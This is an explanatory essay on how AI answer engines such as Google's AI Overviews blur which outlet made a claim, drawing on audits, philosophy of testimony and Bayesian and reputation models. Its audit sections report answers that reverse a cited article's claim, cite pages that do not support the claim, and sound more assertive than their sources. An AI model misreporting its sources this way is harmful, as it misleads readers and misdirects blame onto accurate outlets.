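# How AI answer engines affect the public's ability to track which sources are reliable

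## How a public learns which sources to trust, and what answer engines change

An answer engine replies to a question with a written answer composed from several sources. Examples include chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. Critics argue that these systems make it harder for the public to work out which outlets deserve trust. An outlet here is any organisation or person that publishes under a lasting name, such as a newspaper, news agency, journal or blog. People learn which outlets to believe partly by noticing who published a claim and whether it turned out to be true, and an answer that merges several sources can hide who published each claim.

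In a hypothetical town, the local newspaper, the Courier, reports on a Monday that the tap water has failed a test for lead. A resident reads the story and buys bottled water for a week. On Thursday a rival paper reports that the sample came from a disused pipe, and on Friday the Courier prints a correction. The resident knows the Courier made the mistake, is annoyed with it, and will read its next alarming story more sceptically.

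A neighbour who never sees the Courier asks an answer engine whether the tap water is safe. The answer is four sentences long, and one of them states as fact that the water failed a lead test. Six links follow: the Courier's story, two websites that copied it, a page from the town council, national health advice on lead, and a report about a different town. The neighbour also buys bottled water and later finds out that the claim was false. The Courier may be to blame, or the answer engine may have attached the other town's result to this one. To find out which, the neighbour would have to open several of the six pages.

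### The four steps of source tracking

The resident was doing source tracking, which has four steps: noticing who made a claim, learning whether it was true, adjusting trust in that outlet, and so rewarding or punishing it. Psychologists study the abilities behind it. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) distinguish two of them. Source monitoring is the processes by which people remember and weigh where information came from. They write that it lets people trace claims to accountable origins and discount unreliable testimony. Epistemic vigilance is a sensitivity to a speaker's competence, incentives and possible deceit.

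To notice a source, readers need to see its name while they read. The name also has to last, since a website that changes its title every month can't build a track record. A byline adds the reporter's name to the newspaper's, which lets readers follow a reporter from one employer to the next.

Learning whether the claim was true is harder, because the outcome often emerges weeks later and has to reach the person who read the original story. Readers rarely check a claim themselves, for example by testing their tap water. They depend on the outlet's corrections, on rival outlets with a commercial motive to expose its mistakes, and on fact-checkers, organisations that investigate public claims and publish verdicts.

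To adjust their trust in an outlet, readers must connect these two pieces of knowledge, so they must still remember which outlet made a claim when they learn whether it was true. They must also keep errors in proportion, because a daily newspaper publishes thousands of claims a month and a single error is weak evidence about the rest. Ideally, readers would judge an outlet by its track record, the history of which claims proved true or false. In practice, they judge it by its reputation, what the public believes about its reliability, and this may differ greatly from the record. Some fact-checkers try to close that gap by keeping tallies. The American fact-checker PolitiFact, for example, publishes a running count of its verdicts on individual politicians.

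The last step works only if readers have something the outlet wants and somewhere else to go. They can cancel a subscription, stop visiting or warn their friends. Press regulators can also penalise an outlet regardless of what readers do. The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which oversees most of Britain's national newspapers, can order a member to publish a correction.

Because of these institutions, no single reader has to complete all four steps. If a rival paper, a regulator and a few attentive subscribers give the Courier reason to avoid errors, its inattentive readers benefit too. A public therefore tracks sources collectively and unevenly, and may do so tolerably well even where the average reader is bad at it.

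### How an answer engine produces an answer

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised version of Gemini, the company's language model, that runs alongside the older systems for ranking web pages. The model first turns the user's question into several related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out in its guide for website owners. In the guide's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to further searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

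The ranking systems then retrieve pages from Google's index for each of these searches. The model writes an answer using information from the retrieved pages, and the system adds citations, which are links to pages meant to support the answer. Engineers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to base the answer on current web pages, so that the model relies less on what it learned in training.

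For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. The median overview contained 12 separate factual claims and 8 linked pages. The number of links ranged from 1 to 32, and the neighbour's six was slightly below the median.

### Where the link between claim and outlet can break

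Before the model writes anything, the system selects the pages it will draw on. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Expert and crowd ratings of credibility were slightly higher for these websites than for the cited websites that did appear there. But a reader who scrolled past the overview would see a partly different set of outlets from those it drew on.

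Systems can also use pages without crediting them. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that in 61% of answers, AI models visited more relevant websites than they cited. That measure relies on logs that AI companies disclose, and the researchers suspected that the logs for OpenAI's GPT-4o listed only the sites it went on to cite. If so, the study undercounted the uncredited sites. Some outlets are missing from answers by choice, since many large publishers block AI companies' crawlers to protect their copyright. People who read only merged answers will never learn how careful those outlets are.

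Merging can do subtler damage by removing disagreement between sources. One overview in the sample collected by Xu and colleagues dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, although it cited both a Netflix page that gave 2024 and a Hollywood Reporter page that gave 2023. The year of a film matters little, but a visible conflict between two outlets is often what prompts a reader to find out which of them is careless, and the merged sentence hid that conflict.

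An answer engine can reverse a source's claim when paraphrasing it and still cite that source. In *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) typed "problems with abort" into Google's experimental forerunner of AI Overviews in November 2023. The answer linked abortion to a fourfold risk of infection and cited an article in The Texas Tribune. The article had reported the reverse, that the risk was higher for women who waited after their waters broke too early than for women who ended the pregnancy. Anyone who believed the answer and later learned the truth would have trusted the Tribune less, even though its article was correct.

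Wrong citations are hard to spot because most of them look sound. In a test of 14 models that wrote research reports, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that links nearly always worked and usually led to a page on the right topic, but the page might fail to support the claim in close to half of cases. A reader who checks only that the link opens will usually miss the error.

Finally, a model can write from memory. Training gives it a great deal of information but no reliable record of where each piece came from, so readers have no outlet to credit or blame for what it recalls. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, 15.6% of answers involved no visit to any website although search was switched on, and 30% had no citation. These figures describe models from 2025, and Gemini raised the second one by giving no citations in 92% of its answers. Every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues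 collected had at least one link, but some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages that the researchers could retrieve.

### From lists of links to written answers

For most of their history, search engines returned a list of results ranked by the company, and users chose which to open. Each result carried the name of its website. Search engines later added answer boxes, which Google calls featured snippets, to show a passage from one page above the other results. An answer box kept the outlet's wording and name, although Memon and West note that users already tended to overestimate the box's credibility. Generated answers draw on several pages and use new wording instead of quoting one page.

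AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. In March 2025, Google began testing AI Mode with volunteers. This version is more conversational and takes follow-up questions. By July 2026, Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

People in the industry disagree about what users lose when the list of links becomes less prominent. Memon and West quote Aravind Srinivas, the head of Perplexity, as saying that once a system can answer a question directly, "nobody needs those 10 blue links". They reply that people need the links to see where information comes from, since the BBC is a better source than a random blog. Google has gone some way towards addressing that concern. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*,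 Budaraju (2026) announced changes to how Google displays links that should help users find the sources they value.

Estimates of how many people read such answers depend heavily on what is counted. Pichai reported in *I/O 2026* (2026) that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. By October the separate Gemini app had also reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). A person may count as a user of AI Overviews only because one appeared above their search results, and most searches do not produce one. In the sample from Xu and colleagues, where sport made up half of the searches, an overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

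Getting news from a chatbot is a much rarer habit. The Reuters Institute, a research centre on journalism at Oxford University, surveys news audiences every year, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports these figures:

| Use of AI chatbots for news, 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Used one for news in the past week | 10% (7% in 2025) |
| Main source of news | 1% |
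| Weekly use, youngest age group | 17% |
| Weekly use, oldest age group | 5% |

Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported no rise in Britain or the United States. People who use chatbots for news are disproportionately those who already follow the news closely. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

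The survey counts only standalone chatbots, so it misses people who get news from an AI Overview. It probably misses fewer of them than it might seem, because Google withholds overviews from many searches about breaking news and shows them mainly for background questions. In searches run by Xu and colleagues, overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries, 26.6% of health queries and 39.9% of science queries. If answer engines weaken source tracking, the effect should be easier to find among people looking up a symptom than among people following an election.

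### The erosion claim and two replies

The critics' argument, or erosion claim, is comparative. It holds that when people read claims in merged answers, where they would once have read them in the outlets themselves or reached them through a list of links, each step of source tracking works less well:

1. Readers notice less often who made a claim, because the outlet's name is missing from the text or sits in a row of links beside it.
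2. They learn less often whether the claim was true. The Courier's correction appears in the Courier, which the neighbour does not read. The answer engine may give a different answer next week without any notice that the earlier one was wrong.
3. They adjust their trust in the wrong place. The blame may fall on the answer engine, on all six outlets, on an innocent one such as The Texas Tribune, or on nobody.
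4. They reward and punish outlets less. A reader who never visits a site cannot stop visiting it, and an accurate site gains nothing from an answer that satisfies the reader without a click.

A failure at the first step also prevents the next two, since nobody can revise an opinion of an outlet they never noticed. The fourth can fail even when the others succeed. A reader might remember that the Courier broke a true story and still never open its website. Those visits matter financially, since at least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry advertising that earns money from them. In the opinion essay *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, Gorchinskaya, a media consultant, predicts that as visits decline, outlets that live by informing readers will close and those that publish in order to persuade or sell will remain. Like this forecast, the case for the second and third steps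 rests more on reasoning than on measurement. For instance, Gutoreva and colleagues argue in a position paper that putting search, filtering, synthesis and presentation into a single interface leaves people fewer occasions to calibrate their trust, but they do not test the idea.

The claim that answer engines erode source tracking is also separate from the complaint that these systems make mistakes. A system that was always right could still leave its readers unable to tell a good newspaper from a bad one, which would matter when they had to read the news without it. An error-prone system that named the outlet behind each sentence might leave source tracking largely intact.

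Defenders of answer engines reply that most readers tracked sources poorly long before these systems existed, so there is little for them to erode. They also argue that an AI system could follow the records of far more outlets than any person can and track reliability for readers. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of those who use chatbots for news already ask one to assess how reliable a source is.

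## Philosophical arguments about answers that no one stands behind

Philosophers studied source tracking long before answer engines existed, mostly as part of the theory of testimony, which is about learning something because another person says so. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who knows nothing about a subject, and so has no reliable opinions to judge claims by, can choose between two experts who disagree about it. A juror who did not see the crime has a similar problem when two eyewitnesses contradict each other.

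### How a novice can choose between experts

The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for comparable evidence about experts and discusses five kinds: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their qualifications and ratings, their biases, and their track records.

Novices cannot assess most of an expert's arguments, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression without knowing more. Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

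Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence novices have for deciding whether to trust that expert. Novices can assess a track record even if they can't judge the expert's claims when they are made, because they can check some of those claims later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that novices do not. The same reasoning applies to a mechanic whose repairs work. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

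Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally look up a track record, and some philosophers object that using his tests well already takes expertise. Even when the method works, novices need to know who made the earlier claim, and an AI answer that merges several sources can hide this.

Counting the experts who agree raises a different problem, which Goldman sets out using probability theory. Suppose that two experts believe a hypothesis H. Write X for the first expert's believing it and Y for the second's. The strength of their joint support is how much likelier it is that both would believe H if H is true than if it is false:

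P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = ( P(X | H) / P(X | not H) ) × ( P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H) )

The last factor measures what the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the factor is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if the second expert follows the first only 40% of the time, provided the second is equally likely to follow whether the first is right or wrong.

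The neighbour's six links included the Courier's story and two websites that had copied it. Suppose the Courier is four times as likely to report lead in the water when there is lead as when there isn't. A reader who starts with even odds should put the chance of lead at 80% after reading the story. The two copies shouldn't change that estimate, but matching reports from two independent outlets as reliable as the Courier would raise it to more than 98%, though the neighbour would see three links in either case.

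Goldman ended by asking what kinds of intermediary between experts and novices could make trust less blind. An answer engine is one candidate.

### Five tests and how well they work on chatbots

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five methods people use to decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that chatbots undermine these methods.

| Method | How it works with an ordinary source | Magnus's objection in the case of chatbots |
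|---|---|---|
| Authority | Believe a claim because an established source made it | A chatbot has a model of how people talk but none of the world, so it cannot care about truth |
| Plausibility of style | Believe someone who writes like a specialist, since people tend to pick up the knowledge along with the vocabulary | A chatbot can write like a specialist whether or not its claims are true |
| Plausibility of content | Reject absurd claims, and accept reasonable ones that someone sincerely asserts | Readers can still reject absurd claims, but a chatbot does not distinguish guesses from assertions |
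| Calibration | Test a source on what you already know, then trust it on the rest | Good answers on one topic are little guide to the next |
| Sampling | Believe what several sources agree on | Asking several chatbots helps little, and a reader who also consults other sources hardly needs the chatbot |

Parts of this case are dated. The main example, which Magnus notes worked with ChatGPT 3.5 up to the end of 2023, concerns an obscure philosophical thesis named after James, Rudner and Douglas. ChatGPT could describe a better-known related argument fairly well, but in one exchange it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

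The objection about authority depends on the premise that a chatbot has no model of the world. Magnus considers a possible counterexample, a language model trained on records of the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot would mix up the moves with the history of the game and Shakespeare's play. That reply is hard to reconcile with the fact that general models now write working software.

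Magnus also argues that genuine citations require an ordinary database search, which a language model alone does not do. In 2023, for example, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Answer engines do search, so they can at least direct a reader to a source that has its own authority.

The objection about style does not depend on the premise. If a system writes equally well when it is right and when it is wrong, readers cannot use its style to judge whether an answer is correct, however much knowledge the system contains. There is also recent evidence that answer engines blur the difference between guesses and assertions. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that generated search answers were more assertive and less hedged than their sources warranted. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generated search on the discussion site Reddit, found that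 the generated answers turned people's accounts of their own experience into advice. When "this happened to me" becomes "you could try this", the wording no longer shows readers what kind of evidence they are getting. Comments in a strongly personal voice were also less likely to be selected in the first place.

One obstacle to calibration may remain even if models improve. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because engineers may adjust them between uses. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, users can't tell whether the system has improved in general or someone has patched that one answer. Newspapers also change, when an owner sells or an editor leaves, but readers can often find out. A source's track record indicates whether its next claim is reliable only if much the same process produces both. In an answer engine, the model, the ranking and the available pages can all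 change without the user knowing.

An answer engine's links can suggest more variety than its answer contains, so consulting several pages at once may not make sampling as easy as it seems. According to *Answer Bubbles*, Google's AI Overviews drew 22.1% less content from social platforms than from other sources, even when they cited both. A reader also needs to know whether the claims on those pages were reached independently, as Goldman's formula shows.

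### From recommending sources to writing the answer

Before chatbots, philosophers had asked whether a search engine tells its users anything. On one view, people who google a question learn from whoever wrote the pages they open, and Google only suggests whom to consult, as a friend might.

In a 2012 article, which the Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* summarises and criticises, the philosopher Thomas Simpson called search engines surrogate experts that recommend sources without endorsing what they say. He thought a good search engine should find a relevant page quickly, put credible sources first and rank pages in a defensible order. He thought personalised results threatened the last of these, and saw a case for regulation because he considered objective rankings a public good. The Institute of Network Cultures post argues that personalisation is often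 useful, and that search engines should instead disclose the assumptions behind it.

Other philosophers think that ranking search results comes closer to telling people something. They borrow the term "bent testimony", which Regina Rini introduced in 2017 when writing about fake news on social media. No settled convention determines whether sharing an article means endorsing it, but friends tend to treat it as an endorsement until something goes wrong. Search results are similarly ambiguous. Google sometimes describes its rankings in terms of usefulness and sometimes in terms of trustworthiness, and most users open only the first few links. Someone who reads the top result and says "Google told me" is describing what happened fairly accurately.

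People grow wary of a friend who misleads them, but after a bad search result they usually just search again. Those who regard search engines as testifiers call this a double standard in how people assign blame, and argue that Google should meet the expectations people have of any other testifier. In *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, Habgood-Coote also considers the alternative of treating a search engine as a device that filters pages for relevance.

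An answer engine is much harder to describe as a filter than a search engine is. A ranked link to the Courier is at most a suggestion about what to read, whereas the answer "The water failed a lead test" is a statement about the water. People already respond to such statements much as they respond to testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that when an AI system gives the date of a battle, people may check the date, look for corroboration, or trust the system more on some subjects than on others.

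Answer engines largely remove the old uncertainty about whether a search ranking asserts anything, but they create a new one about who is making the assertion. A reader who found a false statement through a list of links could blame the page's author, while a sentence merged from several sources may have no author to blame.

### Reputation as a stake

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that it matters whether even a true sentence has an author, because the public can track reliability only if speakers stake their reputations on what they say. LLM stands for large language model.

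The argument begins with the premise that most of what people hear is hard for them to verify, so they have to defer to one another, which exposes them to lies and carelessness. To protect themselves, they track how reliable each speaker has been. Speakers stake some of their reputation on what they assert, and listeners trust them more if it proves true and less if it proves false. Listeners may judge a speaker separately on each subject, and they treat a wrong guess more leniently than a wrong assurance. But a speaker can't escape the loss of reputation by disowning a claim after it proves false. TsviBT compares people who excuse a false post by saying it was only chatbot text to people who falsify their accounts.

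Listeners also need to trace a claim back to where it started. In TsviBT's example, David thinks a group should ostracise Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. David treats Bob and Carol as independent witnesses, but both got their information from Eve. Goldman's formula exposes this mistake, which David can avoid only by learning about Eve. If nobody says who made the accusation, it can pass for common knowledge. TsviBT thinks that text from language models consists largely of such unsourced claims.

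The essay mainly criticises people who publish chatbot text as if they had written it. Google does not pretend that a person wrote its AI Overviews, and it supplies links that let readers trace some claims. The argument therefore applies to answer engines only where the links do not support the claim or do not show which outlets copied from which.

Even when every link works, readers can also lose evidence about which claims are worth considering. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that an expert's having written a text is itself evidence that its view is worth considering. An editor's decision to publish can be evidence in the same way. If the Courier is careful, it runs a story about lead only when an editor thinks the evidence is good enough to risk a correction. Nobody makes that decision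 at a website that copies everything. An answer that presents claims from both in the same tone hides this difference.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes a demanding standard for having a reputation to lose, which the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn consider. Under this standard, listeners must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn examined two earlier chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, and concluded that nothing could be bad for them because they had no interests.

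The companies behind chatbots have something to lose, and several philosophers regard them, or their engineers, as the real speakers. Löhr accepts this proxy view for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and receives socks, Amazon owes them an apology. But Löhr thinks the view fails for conversation. A person who asserts something owes the listener a true statement, and the listener is entitled to complain if it is false. With a chatbot, nobody may have this obligation, and Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap.

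Löhr illustrates the gap with an imaginary future Alexa that takes a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. The device works as Amazon advertised, which includes making some mistakes, and Amazon's engineers could neither predict nor control this one. Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible for the failure, although it would be if the device never improved. Alexa does not seem able to bear responsibility either. Löhr sees two options and prefers the first, which is to extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots. The second is to accept that what they produce is not speech and that we have no words for it.

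The gap seems narrower for an answer engine. Löhr's example depends on a device that keeps learning in its owner's home, whereas Google runs its system centrally, decides how the system selects pages, and can change or withhold an answer. No one at Google foresaw the sentence about the neighbour's water, but newspapers are also held responsible for many sentences their owners never saw.

Even if Google accepts responsibility, its reputation is too general to serve the purpose TsviBT describes. A scandal over bad answers may push the company to improve them on average, but it won't help anyone learn whether the Courier is more careful than the website that copied it.

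Wikipedia is evidence that named authors are not essential. Most of its readers don't know who wrote an article, but every change is recorded in a public revision history that anyone can inspect. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) contrasts this with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, whose claims do not come from identifiable authors. Magnus adds that Wikipedia changed its policies to make misinformation harder to insert. The important thing seems to be that people can find where an error came from and do something about it. An answer engine could in principle allow this without a human author.

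### Knowledge from an instrument

Defenders of answer engines can also deny that an answer needs a speaker to stand behind it. Reliabilism, which Goldman helped to develop, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though it has no reputation at stake. Even Magnus believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock.

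*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives the general form of this reply, which is that a sentence can perhaps pass on knowledge as long as it depends reliably on information the system holds, whether or not that information amounts to a belief. The paper then looks for a deeper difference between human assertions and the "quasi-assertions" of chatbots. One can accept the reply without thinking highly of chatbots. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that these outputs have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that the models lack, but they accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

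Magnus objects that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability, because it varies with the system, the date, the subject and the wording of the question. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it does not refute the theory. A thermometer is accurate only within a certain range, and people discover the range by testing it. If tests showed that an answer engine was dependable on film release dates, people could rely on it for those, as long as someone repeated the tests after each update.

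*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises another objection. It argues that a generative system has no internal means of testing, withdrawing or defending a claim, so its users get an answer without anyone having exercised judgement, and that this becomes more dangerous as the systems improve. A reliabilist can reply that a thermometer has no such means either, and that it is enough for somebody to test the instrument from outside.

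Giving advice may require more than reliability. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, argues that an adviser gives people reasons to act on, which is different from being a dependable link in a chain of causes. Philosophers commonly define trustworthiness as reliability plus something else, usually goodwill, which an AI system doesn't have. Löschke therefore proposes a separate standard, credibility, which combines knowledge of a subject with truthfulness. A truthful AI system would not nudge users towards a choice, tell them what they want to hear or pretend to have expertise it lacks. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) stays closer to the common definition of trustworthiness and holds that systems should respond to the needs and vulnerabilities of the people who depend on them.

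Löschke's standard lets people assess a chatbot without asking whether it cares about anyone. But Löschke also thinks that people should weigh an AI system's advice alongside their other reasons, not let it replace them. Weighing the advice is difficult without attribution. If the neighbour had already read the Courier's story, they would mistake an unattributed answer based on it for a second reason to buy bottled water.

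### Whether reliable answers are enough for a public

For an individual reader, the reliabilist reply is strong. If an answer engine were right about tap water 98 times out of 100, and the neighbour had good evidence of this, the neighbour could reasonably believe its answer without knowing which outlets it had used.

The collective worry is about why the answers are right and whether they will stay right. An answer engine may weaken the pressure from readers that keeps its sources careful, whereas a thermometer has no effect on the weather it measures. Reliable answers now could then lead to less reliable answers later, and testing today's answers would not reveal the problem.

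Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes a related argument that distinguishes the reliable transmission of a claim from reflective justification, which requires understanding the reasons for it. People can have reflective justification for only a fraction of what they believe. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and the engineers rely on equations that others established. In Hila's view, this division of labour works if people apply strict standards in their own fields and keep evaluating the sources they use for everything else.

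Hila argues that language models pass on claims that other people have already justified, so the models are only as good as those claims. If people settle for correct results and stop trying to understand them, each person may still hold true beliefs while the community does less of the work that made the results correct. The argument is theoretical, and Hila does not measure any such decline. Hila also does not say how many people have to evaluate sources for everyone else to benefit.

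Language models may tend to lose information that anyone evaluating an answer needs. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people write better than information about who made a claim, where it came from and what evidence counts against it. An answer engine can recover some of this by searching, but outsiders can use it only if the answer shows it.

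Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, argues that search engines are subject to epistemic norms, or standards to do with knowledge, that are independent of what users want. Search engines make some information easier to reach than other information, and Munton thinks this shapes a society's collective imagination and the categories it thinks in. On this view, an answer engine could satisfy every user and still do badly by these standards. The argument gives defenders of answer engines a way to judge a search engine on something other than its merits as a speaker, but it also helps critics by making the effect on public inquiry part of the test.

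A reliabilist can accept this by testing whether a larger process, made up of the outlets, the answer engine and the people who check them, goes on producing true beliefs over many years. The engine would not need to stake a reputation, but careless outlets would still have to face consequences for their errors. Someone other than readers could impose them. If Google kept an accurate record of the Courier's mistakes and used its stories less after each one, the Courier would have a reason to be careful even if its readers had never noticed its name. The public would then depend on Google to keep that record honestly, and would need some way of checking it.

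## Formal models of credit and blame when sources are merged

When a claim proves false, readers should trust the outlet that made it less. Probability theory gives the size of that change, so one can calculate how much less readers learn about each outlet's reliability when an answer engine hides which of several outlets made the claim.

### What one false claim reveals

Suppose there are two kinds of outlet. Careful outlets get 95% of their claims right, and careless ones get 70% right. A reader who knows nothing about the Courier, the newspaper in the tap-water example, puts the chance that it is careless at 0.50. Then one of its claims proves false. Careless outlets make false claims 30% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the Courier is careless rises to

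(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.150 / 0.175 = 0.86

A single mistake is strong evidence here because careless outlets err six times as often as careful ones. A true claim is much weaker evidence, and the Courier would need about six of them to bring the figure back to 0.50.

Now suppose the reader met the claim in a merged answer and knows only that it came from one of two outlets, the Courier or a rival paper. There is an even chance that the Courier made it, in which case the figure of 0.86 applies. Otherwise the rival made it, and the reader has learned nothing about the Courier. The chance that the Courier is careless is the average of the two cases:

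(1/2 × 0.857) + (1/2 × 0.50) = 0.68

With ten possible outlets, the Courier's share of the evidence falls to a tenth:

(1/10 × 0.857) + (9/10 × 0.50) = 0.54

So far the answer engine has passed on every claim correctly. Suppose instead that it makes 20% of all claims false, whichever outlet they came from. (Error rates measured in audits vary widely.) Readers then see false claims 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24% of the time from a careful outlet and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44% of the time from a careless one. Even if the answer names the right outlet, a false claim raises the probability that the outlet is careless only to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.24) = 0.65. Almost half of the false claims that readers see were true when the outlet published them.

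| What the reader knows about the false claim | Chance that the Courier is careless, if the engine adds no errors | The same, if the engine turns 20% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| The Courier made it | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| One of two outlets made it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| One of ten outlets made it | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Merging sources spreads suspicion across them without reducing the total. In a group of ten outlets, the expected number of careless ones rises from 5 to 5.36 after one makes a false claim, whether or not the reader knows which one. If the reader knows it was the Courier, the whole increase falls on the Courier. If not, each outlet takes a tenth of the increase, including the nine that didn't make the claim. A reader who cancels a subscription once the chance of carelessness passes 0.75 would therefore drop the Courier if they knew it had made the claim, and otherwise would drop none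 of the ten.

Few readers make these calculations, but the figures show the most that even a perfect reasoner could learn. They hold only if the outlet at fault is among those the reader suspects. If the answer doesn't list that outlet, the reader will suspect only outlets that were not at fault.

### Why accuracy pays less in a group

Merging also reduces what an outlet earns by being accurate. Suppose the Courier can pay £200 to have a story checked, which cuts the chance of a false claim from 30% to 5%, and each percentage point of suspicion costs it £100 in lost subscriptions. When readers know who made the claim, suspicion rises to 85.7% if it proves false and falls to 42.4% if it proves true. The check prevents a false claim in a quarter of cases, avoiding 43 points of suspicion each time, so it is worth about £1,080. When an answer merges ten outlets, the same check is worth only about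 £108, so the Courier would save money by skipping it.

Economists have studied this problem in other groups whose members share a name. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as the sum of its members' past conduct, which outsiders observe only in part. One of the applications in Tirole's 1993 working paper is a firm whose customers see the average quality of its products but don't know which worker made which item. Some workers always do good work and some never do. The rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, weigh the effort of good work against the risk that the firm will catch and fire them.

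The model can settle into either of two states with the same workers and costs. In one, the opportunists do good work, so customers pay high prices and the jobs are worth keeping. In the other, the opportunists shirk, prices are low, and the threat of losing the job is too small to change anyone's behaviour. Customers can't identify individual workers to punish them, so good work depends on the firm.

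Readers who judge an answer engine as a whole are like those customers, and the outlets are like the workers. Like the firm, the engine could drop outlets that make mistakes. But Tirole's workers share the firm's profits, whereas an outlet that an answer cites may get few visits and no payment, so it would lose little by being dropped. Many outlets also have readers of their own, who can reward them directly. The model therefore fits best where an outlet depends on answer engines for its audience and earns something from appearing in them.

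Tirole's other main result is that, in a version of the model about corruption, a single bad period can leave a group with a poor reputation permanently. People who cheated in that period have less to gain from honesty afterwards, because their past may come out anyway. Newcomers are then suspected because of what earlier members did, conclude that honesty won't benefit them for a long time, and cheat as well. A short crackdown doesn't break the cycle. The result depends on outsiders being unable to tell newcomers from old members, so it applies to readers who see only merged answers but not to those who know the outlets by name.

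Blame for the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal spread to other German carmakers, even though buyers could see which company had made each car. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal lowered consumers' valuations of the other German manufacturers' cars by $2,057 on average and cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%.

A shared reputation can also improve incentives, depending on whose effort matters. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2021) models a brand in which one "global" player, such as McDonald's, works in every market and a different "local" player, such as an individual restaurant, works in each. Pooling customers' experiences gives customers better evidence about the global player, so it shirks less, but also tempts each local player to rely on the others' efforts. A shared brand helps if the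 global player bears all the costs of quality and does harm if the local players bear them all. In mixed cases, the best arrangement pays the local players more than their proportionate share of revenue.

An answer engine resembles the global player, and the outlets resemble the local ones. So if Google puts its own name on every answer, it may write the answers more carefully, but outlets may become less careful about what they publish. Reporting is expensive and the outlets pay for it, so news is closer to the harmful case. If the analogy holds, the model implies that paying outlets generously is better than relying on the engine's reputation.

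In *The benefit of collective reputation*, Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019) found another possible benefit when two firms share a brand. Sharing makes each firm less tempted in the short run to lower quality while relying on its good reputation, although in the long run each is tempted to rely on the other's investment in quality. Which effect is stronger depends on customers' prior beliefs and how well they can observe quality.

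### Reporting what readers expect

Even when readers know who published a claim, accurate reporting doesn't always improve the publisher's reputation. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that outlets that want to look reliable may slant their reports towards what readers already believe.

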